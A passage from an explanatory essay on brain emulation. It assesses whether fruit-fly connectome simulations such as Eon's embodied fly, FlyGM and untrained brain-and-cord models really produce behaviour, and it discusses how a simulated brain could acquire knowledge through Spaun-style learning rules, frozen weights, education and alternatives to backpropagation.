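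A short script could make the same decisions: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar at the mouth, and otherwise walk towards the stronger taste. Connected to the same controllers, it would produce a very similar video. Carboncopies Foundation, which wants brain emulation to succeed, adds in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body with built-in balance and walking can make even random signals look like behaviour. The lit-up neurons in the video are also misleading, since they come from a separate model of the visual system that Eon describes as somewhat "decorative". The connectome may still have contributed something, but the video can't show that it did anything a script couldn't.

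The 91 percent figure seems to come from the 2024 paper, where it is the share of predictions about taste and grooming circuits that were correct. That paper simulated a brain without a body, so the figure doesn't measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

Eon is open about most of this in its technical post. It compares the output neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which tell you a lot about where the car will go without a simulation of its engine. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but the part Eon likens to an engine is what makes the fly look alive. Eon also admits that its engineers chose some of the links between brain and body fairly arbitrarily, and that the result doesn't prove that structure alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour. In the announcement, Andregg mentioned that the fly can't form long-term memories and that nobody had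 scanned its body. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu agreed that it isn't a full copy of a fly and suggested calling it an "embodied model", which is a fair name for it, unlike "upload".

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington responded with an experiment they called the digital sphinx. They connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body, then used reinforcement learning to train a network that translates the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated body walked like a fly.

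This is possible because suitable decoders can extract almost any function from a varied group of neurons, which is also why the Neural Engineering Framework works. Brunton's training process had to find a decoder that turned the worm's activity into a fly's gait. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that even 300 neurons are enough for this. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia research campus thinks any random network connected to Eon's body model might also have produced a walking fly.

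So when a connectome model walks after training, the training may deserve all the credit. The obvious check is to give other wiring the same training, as Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, had already done in February. Their network, FlyGM, has one unit for each neuron in the fly's brain, and the connections between units are fixed by the connectome. Nearly everything else is trainable:

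$$\mathbf{h}_v(t+1) = f\Big(\sum_u W_{vu}\,\mathbf{h}_u(t),\ \boldsymbol{\eta}_v\Big)$$

The state $\mathbf{h}_v$ of each unit is a list of 32 numbers. $W_{vu}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $u$ to neuron $v$, made negative if those synapses are inhibitory. Training adjusts the function $f$, which all units share, and $\boldsymbol{\eta}_v$, which describes each neuron's properties. It also adjusts how sensory information enters the network and how the output becomes movement. FlyGM first learned to imitate an existing controller, then improved through reinforcement learning until it could walk, turn and fly.

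Jin and colleagues trained three other networks in the same way. The table gives the average error in the fly's direction, in degrees, at a walking speed of 3 centimetres a second.

| Network | Walking straight | Turning sharply |
|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Connectome with partners shuffled, same number of connections per neuron | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Fully random connections | 11.3 | 125.4 |
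| Ordinary neural network | 7.2 | 13.9 |

The network with the real wiring did best and learned faster. But in straight walking, the shuffled network was only about two degrees worse, and an ordinary network with no biological wiring did slightly better than the shuffled one. The connectome is evidently a good starting point for learning to move a fly's body, but walking doesn't depend on it.

Training can hide errors in a model's wiring. Jin and colleagues treated glutamate as an excitatory transmitter, although it often inhibits in the fly's brain. Many of the network's connections therefore probably had the wrong sign, yet it still learned to walk better than the models it was compared with.

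### What the wiring does without training

It is better to test the wiring itself without training anything. Such a test also needs the nerve cord, which two maps now include, BANC from a female fly and MaleCNS from a male. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026), who presented BANC in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, found that sensory neurons mostly influence muscles in the same part of the body, forming local loops that longer connections link together. This suggests that simple reflexes should be the easiest behaviours to get from wiring alone.

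In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) ran both maps in simulated bodies in November, using the neuron equations of Shiu and colleagues. When a behaviour did not appear, an engineered substitute could take over, and the paper reports which results relied on one.

| Behaviour | Female wiring | Male wiring | Substitute used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extends proboscis to sugar on the mouthparts | Yes | Yes | None |
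| Extends proboscis to sugar under the feet | No | No | None |
| Resists a push on a leg joint | In one direction | Yes | None |
| Signals take-off when an object looms | No | Yes | A detector that reads the escape neurons |
| Holds the body up and walks on six legs | No | No | A walking controller |
| Flies stably | No | No | A trained flight controller |

The results for individual legs fall in between. With spiking neurons, the leg circuits almost never produced a rhythm. Muñoz Arias then switched to neurons that output a smooth firing rate, as in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* (Pugliese, Chou and colleagues, 2025). With these neurons, about five of the six leg circuits oscillated in the male, and three did in the female. But the six legs never coordinated, and the fly fell over.

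The brain could still steer the substitutes. With both maps, for instance, activating the neuron DNa04 on one side made the flying body turn towards that side. The pattern fits the idea of local loops quite well. The wiring supplies reflexes, rhythms and commands, but not the coordination that turns them into walking or flying.

Muñoz Arias shuffled the wiring in several ways to find out which details matter. Swapping connections across the whole nervous system silenced the feeding neuron MN9. Shuffling only the number of synapses in each connection nearly silenced it too. But when each connection could move only to another neuron of the same cell type, MN9 fired about as much as before, or more. Feeding therefore depends on which types of neuron connect and how strongly, but not on exactly which individual cells do. The leg reflex, however, was weaker when connections moved between cells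 of the same type, in most of the tests that could detect a difference.

Some of these comparisons are weak because they use only five shuffled networks. If shuffling made no difference, the real network would have the highest or lowest of the six scores one time in three by chance. Muñoz Arias therefore gives more weight to results that agree across both flies and several kinds of shuffle.

Replacing the simulated muscles with motors or other devices hardly affected the leg reflex, which remained after 39 of 40 changes. Walking speed varied from about 5 to 14 millimetres a second, depending on the device. The reflex seems to come from the wiring, while walking speed comes from the body and the substitute controller.

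### Did the fly's wiring find the food?

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, October 2026) seems to show much more. The team put the female wiring into a body and had it search nine arenas for 32 odour sources. The fly reached 95 percent of them. It reached 18 percent when the team shuffled the wiring but kept the number and sign of each neuron's connections. They concluded that navigation needs the real wiring.

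Muñoz Arias rebuilt the experiment and reached a different conclusion. The program that links brain to body contains a hand-written rule, which slows the legs on the side where the odour is stronger so that the fly turns towards it. The rule multiplies the speed of those legs by

$$1 - 0.8\,|e|\,v$$

where $e$ is the difference in odour between left and right. The network supplies only $v$, a number that says how attractive the odour is. In the rebuilt version, $v$ was 1.5 with the real wiring and 0.15 with shuffled wiring. If $e$ is 0.5, the real wiring slows the legs to 40 percent of their speed, which is a sharp turn, while the shuffled wiring slows them only to 94 percent.

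The way to test this is to set $v$ by hand, so that the network no longer affects the turn.

| Version of the rebuilt experiment | Sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 22.8 |
| Shuffled wiring | 6.2 |
| Real wiring, odour rule switched off | 1.9 |
| Real wiring, $v$ set to 1 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring, $v$ set to 1 | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body removed, $v$ set to 1 | 24.8 |

The mushroom body normally determines whether a fly finds an odour attractive. When $v$ was set by hand, the simulated fly found food just as well without a mushroom body, but it did no better than a random walk when the rule was off. The rebuild was not exact, since its intact fly reached fewer sources than the original, but the pattern is clear.

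Minnick and colleagues had similarly found that fixing $v$ restored navigation in flies with no mushroom body, and they acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show that the connectome computes the turn. Their shuffling test does show that the real wiring carries a signal from the nose to the neurons that judge odours, and that random wiring mostly loses it, though carrying this signal is far less than finding food.

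The tests outside the body are more informative. The team chose 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew and wrote down in advance what would count as success. Seven passed, including feeding in response to sugar, suppression of feeding by bitter tastes, and activation of an escape neuron by looming objects. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least about 2 percent of its target's synapses. Taste neurons in the legs supply only 0.02 percent of MN9's input, which is why sugar under the feet had no effect, as Muñoz Arias also found. Real flies do extend the proboscis when they step in sugar, so the models are missing something.

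### What is missing from the models

A wiring diagram omits things a simulation needs. A 2026 review, *Connectomes*, describes a simulation built from one as "a twin of the wiring", running under assumed dynamics. Its builders have to infer whether each neuron excites or inhibits others, and assume that a connection with twice as many synapses is twice as strong.

The fly's escape circuit shows how one omission can break a behaviour. Looming objects activate the giant fibre, a large neuron that triggers a jump by activating a motor neuron in the leg. In the model, the giant fibre couldn't activate the motor neuron because only 13 chemical synapses connect them. In a living fly, gap junctions, which the model omitted, carry much of the signal. When Minnick and colleagues added a strong enough link by hand, the motor neuron fired every time the giant fibre did.

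Smell had the opposite problem, with too many cells responding. An odour activates 5 to 10 percent of the smell-encoding cells in a real fly's mushroom body, but it activated 68 percent of them in the model. The main cause was a class of neurons that work largely through electrical links in the fly. The model treated their chemical synapses as fully excitatory, so they kept one another active even after the odour had gone. Reducing those synapses to 15 percent strength brought the response down to a realistic level.

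Even the successes are imprecise. When the sugar neurons were driven at 200 spikes a second, MN9 fired about 20 times a second in Muñoz Arias's simulation of the female network, but only 1.9 times a second in Minnick and colleagues' simulation. Both simulations used the same animal's wiring and the same neuron equations, but different versions of the synapse data and different lists of cells. Shiu and colleagues had warned that the model's absolute firing rates were unlikely to be accurate.

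The wiring may still determine walking even though the simulated fly failed to walk. The neuron model may be too simple, the connection strengths may be wrong, or the simulated body may differ from a fly's. Muñoz Arias notes, for example, that the flight body stops rotating about four times faster than a real fly does. But fixing these problems will require measurements that are not in the connectome.

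### What would settle the question

Better controls would help most. Researchers should run the real wiring, several kinds of shuffled wiring and another animal's wiring through the same connection to the body. If they train anything, every network should get the same training. They should also test a short script with no brain model, because a video can't rule out that such a script produces the behaviour. As the odour experiment shows, even a shuffling test can mislead if the program reduces the network's output to one number.

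Models also have to predict what happens when an experimenter interferes with the brain, because very different networks can produce the same normal behaviour. Shiu and colleagues tested such predictions for feeding and grooming against living flies. A harder test would cover hundreds of neurons involved in walking, escape and navigation, and researchers would publish the predictions before the experiments. The model would have to predict the results better than networks with shuffled connections, and better than the guess that silencing one neuron changes nothing.

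The strongest evidence would be behaviour that nobody used to tune the model. Suppose researchers tuned a model of a fly's brain using only feeding and grooming, then put it in a body, and it walked, escaped from predators and courted other flies without further changes. A script written for feeding and grooming could not do that. The model's internal activity should also match a real fly's. Carboncopies Foundation suggests checking whether a digital fly has the same internal compass as a real one, the pattern of brain activity that tracks which way the fly is facing.

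No model has come close to passing all these tests. For now, wiring and a simple neuron model can predict many short pathways from a sense organ to a muscle, but not the coordinated behaviour of a whole fly.

### From flies to people

Success in flies would make human brain emulation more plausible. It would show that, for at least one animal with a complex brain, a model can leave out most of what happens inside cells. If simple model neurons were enough, that would also support the lower estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain, and make an expensive human brain scan easier to justify.

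But flies are an unusually easy case. Many of their neurons have counterparts in every other fly, so a biologist can look up what DNa02 does and connect it to the steering. Nobody has a comparable list of neurons for the human cortex, and a rule that works for fly neurons might fail for human neurons, which have much larger dendrites.

The bigger difference is that much of the behaviour these models reproduce is innate. Flies extend the proboscis to sugar without having to learn it, and the wiring behind this is similar from one fly to the next, whereas people have to learn to read or do algebra, and the connections behind those abilities probably differ from person to person. In the fly, feeding survived when connections were moved to other cells of the same type. Moving connections this way in a human cortex might leave reflexes intact but erase everything the person had learned. A method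 accurate enough to copy a fly's feeding circuit could therefore be too inaccurate to copy an educated human brain.

If the wiring alone can't make a fly walk, that result would also have limits, because researchers could add gap junctions, receptors and neuromodulators and try again. Only a failure with all of these included would be a serious reason to doubt that anyone could emulate a human brain at the level of neurons and synapses.

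## Where would a simulated brain's knowledge come from?

People have to learn most of what they know, such as how to read a contract or repair a pump. A simulated brain with human-level ability would need a vast store of such knowledge and a way to add to it. Its builders could calculate the connections that hold the knowledge, as Spaun's builders mostly did. They could also copy the connections from a person's brain or let the simulated brain learn.

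### What Spaun learns and what its builders supplied

Spaun's knowledge comes from four places, and only two of them change while the model runs.

| What Spaun knows | Where it comes from | Does it change during a run? |
|---|---|---|
| What digits look like | Training on images beforehand | No |
| How to store, bind, compare and move | Weights calculated by least squares | No |
| Which gamble pays best | Weights that change with reward | Yes, and the change lasts |
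| The rule behind a set of examples | A running average held in neural activity | Yes, but it fades |

The visual system learned by compressing images of natural scenes and handwritten digits and trying to rebuild them from the compressed version. Its connections have stayed fixed since training. For most of the rest of the model, Eliasmith says that least-squares optimisation "replaces learning".

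In the gambling task, Spaun compares each reward with the reward it predicted. If the prediction is 0.72 for an option that gives a reward of 1 on 72 percent of trials, a win produces an error of 0.28 and a loss produces an error of −0.72. These errors cancel out on average, so the prediction stays roughly the same until the odds change. Simulated dopamine neurons carry the error to the basal ganglia, where it changes connection weights.

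Spaun holds the rule it infers on a pattern task in the activity of its simulated neurons. The rule fades with that activity, so Spaun can't recall a solved pattern the next day.

The only lasting thing Spaun learns for itself, then, is which of three options is best. Eliasmith argues that this still matters because the weights change inside a working brain model without disrupting its other tasks, which smaller models can't demonstrate. That is true, but the test is easy to pass when the changes are confined to one small part of the model.

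### A rule that could learn Spaun's parts

Could a brain ever arrive at weights like the calculated ones? MacNeil and Eliasmith (2011), in *Fine-Tuning and the Stability of Recurrent Neural Networks*, derived a rule that approaches them gradually. It starts from the decoders. If a group of neurons should represent $\mathbf{x}$ but its decoded estimate is $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, the error is $\mathbf{E} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The change in each decoder that reduces the squared error fastest is

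$$\Delta\mathbf{d}_i = \kappa\,\mathbf{E}\,a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ and $\kappa$ is a learning rate that sets the size of the step. Real neurons have weights instead of decoders, so the next step is to multiply both sides by the receiving neuron's gain $\alpha_j$ and encoder $\mathbf{e}_j$:

$$\Delta\omega_{ij} = \kappa\,\alpha_j\,(\mathbf{e}_j\cdot\mathbf{E})\,a_i$$

Engineers call this rule Prescribed Error Sensitivity. *Learning to Approximate Functions Using Nb-doped SrTiO3 Memristors* (2020) adapts it to electronic components whose resistance serves as the weight. The rule is biologically plausible because everything in it is available at the synapse, including the sending neuron's activity and the current that the error signal produces in the receiving neuron.

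In the explanation of the Neural Engineering Framework, two simplified neurons transmit $x$ through weights of −2 and 2 to a neuron whose preferred direction is −1 and whose gain is 2. For the connection to compute $|x|$ instead, both weights must be −2. When $x$ is −0.5, only the second neuron is active, at 0.5. The estimate is −0.5 but should be 0.5, so the error is 1. With a learning rate of 0.4, the second weight changes by 0.4 × 2 × (−1) × 1 × 0.5 = −0.4, from 2 to 1.6. The first neuron is silent, so its weight stays at −2, which is already correct. Each repetition moves the second weight a tenth of the remaining distance to −2, and after 22 repetitions it is about −1.6.

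MacNeil and Eliasmith tested the rule on a model of the roughly 40 neurons that hold a goldfish's eyes in position. This circuit is a memory like those in Spaun, and its recurrent connections must be accurate to within about 1 percent or the eyes drift too fast. A longer time constant in the table means slower drift.

| Network | Time constant of drift (seconds) | Error in eye position (degrees) |
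|---|---|---|
| Weights from least squares | 41 | 0.13 |
| The same, after random changes of about 30% | 11 | 2.16 |
| The damaged network, after 20 minutes of learning | 99 | 0.67 |
| Least-squares weights, after 20 minutes of learning | 122 | 0.18 |
| Real goldfish | 66 on average | – |

Learning partly repaired the damage. The network drifted less with the learned weights than with the calculated ones, probably because the calculation assumes smooth firing rates and the network uses spikes. But the error in position was still five times what it had been before the damage.

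### Where the error signal comes from

When a goldfish's eyes slip, its eye-movement system sends a small corrective command, which the rule uses as the error signal $\mathbf{E}$. Most of Spaun has no such ready-made error signal.

Eliasmith writes that a spike-based rule can learn all of Spaun's elements, citing separate studies of its memories, visual system and binding operation. But he admits that explaining how a brain could generate the error signals this learning needs, and send each to the right place, "remains a significant challenge". Laboratory tests usually bypass this problem. In *A Robust Learning Rule for Soft-Bounded Memristive Synapses* (2022), for example, the error comes from comparing the learning neurons with another group that already has the right answer, which the designer's method calculated. Such a test shows that the rule can transfer knowledge from one connection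 to another once someone has supplied it.

Movement is the easiest case. The adaptive arm controller in *Nengo and low-power AI hardware for robust, embedded neurorobotics* (2020) treats the main controller's output as the error, so the adaptive neurons learn to supply some of the force that controller would otherwise have to supply. Prediction can also supply errors. In *Predicting non-linear dynamics by stable local learning*, Gilra and Gerstner (2017) trained spiking neurons to predict the motion of a two-jointed arm by feeding the output error back through fixed random connections. A brain could get that error by comparing its prediction with where the arm then went.

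Reasoning is harder to learn because no part of the body signals an error when a circular convolution comes out wrong. Someone who attempts a Raven's problem may learn only whether the answer was right, and the brain somehow has to work out which of its many synapses to change. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Eliasmith adds that learning could become very demanding as vectors get longer, and that a brain, unlike a model trained one element at a time, learns while everything else is running.

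### Copied knowledge and frozen weights

Copying a brain avoids the problem of error signals at first, because the person's experience has already set the synapses. A sufficiently accurate scan would capture the person's vocabulary, job skills and childhood memories. But it would contain nothing from after the person's death, and to learn anything more, the simulation would need the rules by which synapses change.

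Most brain simulations leave those rules out and run with frozen, or fixed, weights. Living synapses change on several timescales:

| Change | How long it takes | What happens | How well researchers can model it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term plasticity | Hundreds of milliseconds to seconds | A recently used synapse passes on a stronger or weaker signal | Fairly well |
| Long-term strengthening and weakening | Minutes to hours | Synapses change lastingly | Well only under particular laboratory conditions |
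| Structural plasticity | Days to weeks | Neurons grow new synapses and remove old ones | Poorly |

The fastest changes are simple to calculate. If each spike uses half of the neurotransmitter ready for release, and the supply recovers slowly, three quick spikes have relative effects of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The best-known rule for long-term change is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires a few milliseconds before the receiving one and weakens if it fires just after. Real synapses also respond to dopamine, sleep, stress and the production of new proteins, which the rule does not include.

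Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on plasticity and learning. The plasticity scale runs from completely static networks to ones that grow and prune connections. The learning scale runs from no learning to learning on timescales of seconds, days and finally years.

The rules for how synapses change are hard to discover because researchers need to know a synapse's strength before an experience, the activity during it, and the strength afterwards. Methods that show whole circuits in enough detail work only on dead tissue, so they give one measurement per brain. If a scan shows a strong synapse, it may have strengthened because the two neurons often fired together, or because they fired together just before a reward. Both rules fit the scan, but they predict different changes later.

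Researchers can partly get around this. They can stimulate synapses in a slice of living tissue and measure them repeatedly, though the stimulation is artificial. They can also watch some synapses near the surface of a living mouse's brain grow and shrink for weeks, but those are a tiny sample. For the worm, Zanichelli and colleagues list about ten connectomes that include five stages of development, so biologists can compare animals of different ages. This comparison works because worms are wired so similarly to one another, and it would work much less well for people.

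Another option is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in known ways and destroy them at set times to measure their chemistry. Nobody knows how many such measurements would be needed. A million would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, according to the 2026 analysis that forecast that human-level AI would arrive before emulation.

A frozen copy could still do a lot. The closest human case is Henry Molaison, whose surgeon removed most of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain in 1953 to treat epilepsy. Molaison could hold a conversation and scored above average on an intelligence test, but he forgot people soon after meeting them. A frozen copy of an engineer might similarly answer questions and solve short problems. Language models also do useful work with frozen weights.

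But a copy with frozen weights would be more impaired than Molaison. He got better with practice at tracing a star seen in a mirror, though he didn't remember practising, and the copy couldn't improve even at that. If the model also left out short-term plasticity, the copy might forget what it was doing within seconds, since some neuroscientists think working memory depends on these brief changes in synaptic strength.

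Frozen weights also prevent self-repair. In the goldfish model, random errors of 30 percent made the eyes drift four times faster until learning corrected most of the damage. Any scan of a human brain will also contain errors. A copy that can learn might correct some of them, so a copy with frozen weights would probably need a more accurate scan.

### Educating a simulated child

Alan Turing proposed a third source of knowledge, education, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* in 1950. He guessed that a machine able to pass for a person in conversation would need about a billion binary digits of storage, and estimated that he could write a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would need fifty years to fill it. He suggested instead writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little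 mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

Turing also saw why rewards and punishments would not be enough. The amount of information they give a pupil can't exceed the number of them. Setting the 164 trillion synapses in a human neocortex over 20 years means setting about 260,000 every second. Rewards and punishments are far less frequent than that, so most of the information has to come through the senses, with the brain producing its own error signals, perhaps by predicting what it will see or hear next. Language models learn this way, since every word of the training text tests a prediction.

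The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits. That is one bit for every 27,000 synapses in the neocortex, too little to specify each synapse individually. But a simulated child would still need workable versions of what the genome does supply, including rules for growth and learning, and drives such as hunger and curiosity. Hubel and Wiesel found that covering one of a kitten's eyes in its first few months leaves the cat almost blind in that eye, while covering an adult cat's eye does little harm. The learning rules evidently change with age, so the simulation would also need a timetable for those changes. Eliasmith concedes that Spaun explains little about how a brain develops from birth.

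A body lets the child see the results of its own actions. In a small 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in a carousel. One kitten walked and the other rode in a basket that the first moved, so both saw much the same things. The walkers developed normal visual control of their movements. The riders didn't stretch out their paws when approaching a surface, and they failed to avoid a drop, though they recovered after a few days of moving freely.

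This is good evidence that a body matters for learning to move, but it doesn't show that a body matters as much for abstract thought. Turing's counterexample was Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind before the age of two but got an excellent education because she and her teacher could communicate in both directions. Language models have learned law and mathematics without a body. A simulated brain might need a body more than a language model does, since evolution shaped its learning rules for an animal that moves, but a crude body and a good teacher could be enough.

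Time is a bigger obstacle. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the Fudan University simulation of 86 billion neurons ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Even at the faster speed, a 20-year upbringing would take 1,300 years, and the first attempts would surely go wrong. To finish in under 20 years, developers would have to make the simulation run faster than a real brain. The simulated child would then need a simulated world or recorded lessons, because human teachers couldn't keep up.

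### Brain-like learning against backpropagation

A simulated child also needs a learning rule that works in a large network. The most successful one is backpropagation, which compares the output with the right answer and works backwards, layer by layer, to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) explains that researchers long considered backpropagation implausible in the cortex because it requires coordination across the whole network, communication over long distances, and backward connections exactly as strong as the forward ones.

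Direct feedback alignment drops the matching connections. The two methods calculate the error $\boldsymbol{\delta}_l$ for layer $l$ as follows:

$$\text{backpropagation: } \boldsymbol{\delta}_l = (\mathbf{W}_{l+1}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\delta}_{l+1})\odot\sigma'(\mathbf{a}_l) \qquad \text{direct feedback: } \boldsymbol{\delta}_l = (\mathbf{B}_l\boldsymbol{\delta}_L)\odot\sigma'(\mathbf{a}_l)$$

Here $\sigma'(\mathbf{a}_l)$ measures how sensitive each unit is to its input at that moment, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Backpropagation sends the next layer's error back through that layer's weights, $\mathbf{W}_{l+1}$, whereas direct feedback sends the output error, $\boldsymbol{\delta}_L$, straight to every layer through fixed random connections, $\mathbf{B}_l$. Random feedback can work because the forward weights adjust during training until the feedback pushes them in a useful direction.

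In *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave each layer a small helper network that predicts the answer from that layer's activity. The sensitivity of the helper's output to each unit replaces the random connections. The table gives the percentage of images that networks classified correctly on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories.

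| Network | Backpropagation | Random feedback | Helper networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers | 51 | 36 | 48 |
| AlexNet, a deeper network | 61 | 48 | 62 |
| ResNet-32, much deeper | 68 | 15 | 50 |

The last row is the most important. Backpropagation did best in the deepest network, while both alternatives did worse there than in AlexNet. The helpers are not purely local either, because training each one passes errors back through its two layers.

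*Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) reports a more encouraging result on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories. Dale's constraint is that each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits them all. The network had five convolutional layers and learned by a local Hebbian rule, in which a synapse changes according to the activity of the neurons it joins. It beat an ordinary network with the same number of hidden neurons. An earlier Hebbian method had included the right answer among its five best guesses only 37 percent of the time. But the new network used symmetric forward and backward pathways, which are one reason backpropagation is implausible as a model of learning in the brain.

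These tests are small. ResNet-32 has about half a million weights, and the largest language models have over a million times as many. In their survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) find that networks have become far more varied in how they compute, but that the largest ones still learn by backpropagation or closely related methods. They think hardware is partly responsible. Today's chips are best at large blocks of identical arithmetic, which suits backpropagation, and they handle scattered local updates badly. This puts brain-like learning rules at a disadvantage, though slow hardware doesn't explain why they lose accuracy in deeper networks.

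Human brains learn, so some learning rule that brains can use must work in a network that large. Until someone finds it, modellers can train a spiking network with a form of backpropagation that treats each spike as a smooth curve. The knowledge then comes from training data, as in a language model, and the modellers have to show that the spikes and the anatomy add something.

### A memory test for a copied brain

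The most informative experiment would be to build a model from an animal's connectome, have it form a new memory, and check whether it keeps that memory as the animal does. Flies are the obvious choice, because biologists know roughly how a fly learns to avoid an odour it smelled while receiving electric shocks. The odour activates a small set of cells in the mushroom body. Dopamine neurons respond to the shock and weaken those cells' connections to neurons that promote approach. The fly thus has a built-in error signal that reaches the connections that need to change, and nobody can specify an equivalent for human reasoning.

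Researchers would set the model's plasticity rule using some odours and short delays, then publish predictions for other odours and longer delays. They would train the model and live flies in the same way, then test both after a few minutes, a few hours and a day. Before testing the model, they would return every simulated neuron to its resting voltage, so that the memory could survive only in the synapses.

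To pass, the model must do more than avoid the odour, since a two-line program that lowers an odour's score after each shock could do that. It should also reproduce the effect of rest between training sessions. Flies remember for days after ten sessions with breaks, but forget sooner after ten without breaks. The model should also predict which dopamine neurons an experimenter has to silence to prevent the memory, and do so better than a model with shuffled wiring. A version with frozen weights should fail the test completely.

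Current fly models would probably fail as well. In Minnick and colleagues' model, each odour activated far too many cells in the mushroom body until the team weakened some synapses by hand. Without that correction, two unrelated odours would share about two-thirds of their active cells, so a model trained to avoid one would avoid almost every other odour too.

The way a better model failed would also suggest what was wrong with it. If it confused odours after a few minutes, the fault would probably be in the wiring or the neuron model. If it remembered for an hour but not for a day, it would probably need the slower chemistry, because a fly's longest-lasting memories depend on making new proteins. If a simple rule worked at every delay, people planning to copy larger brains could try leaving out most of that chemistry.
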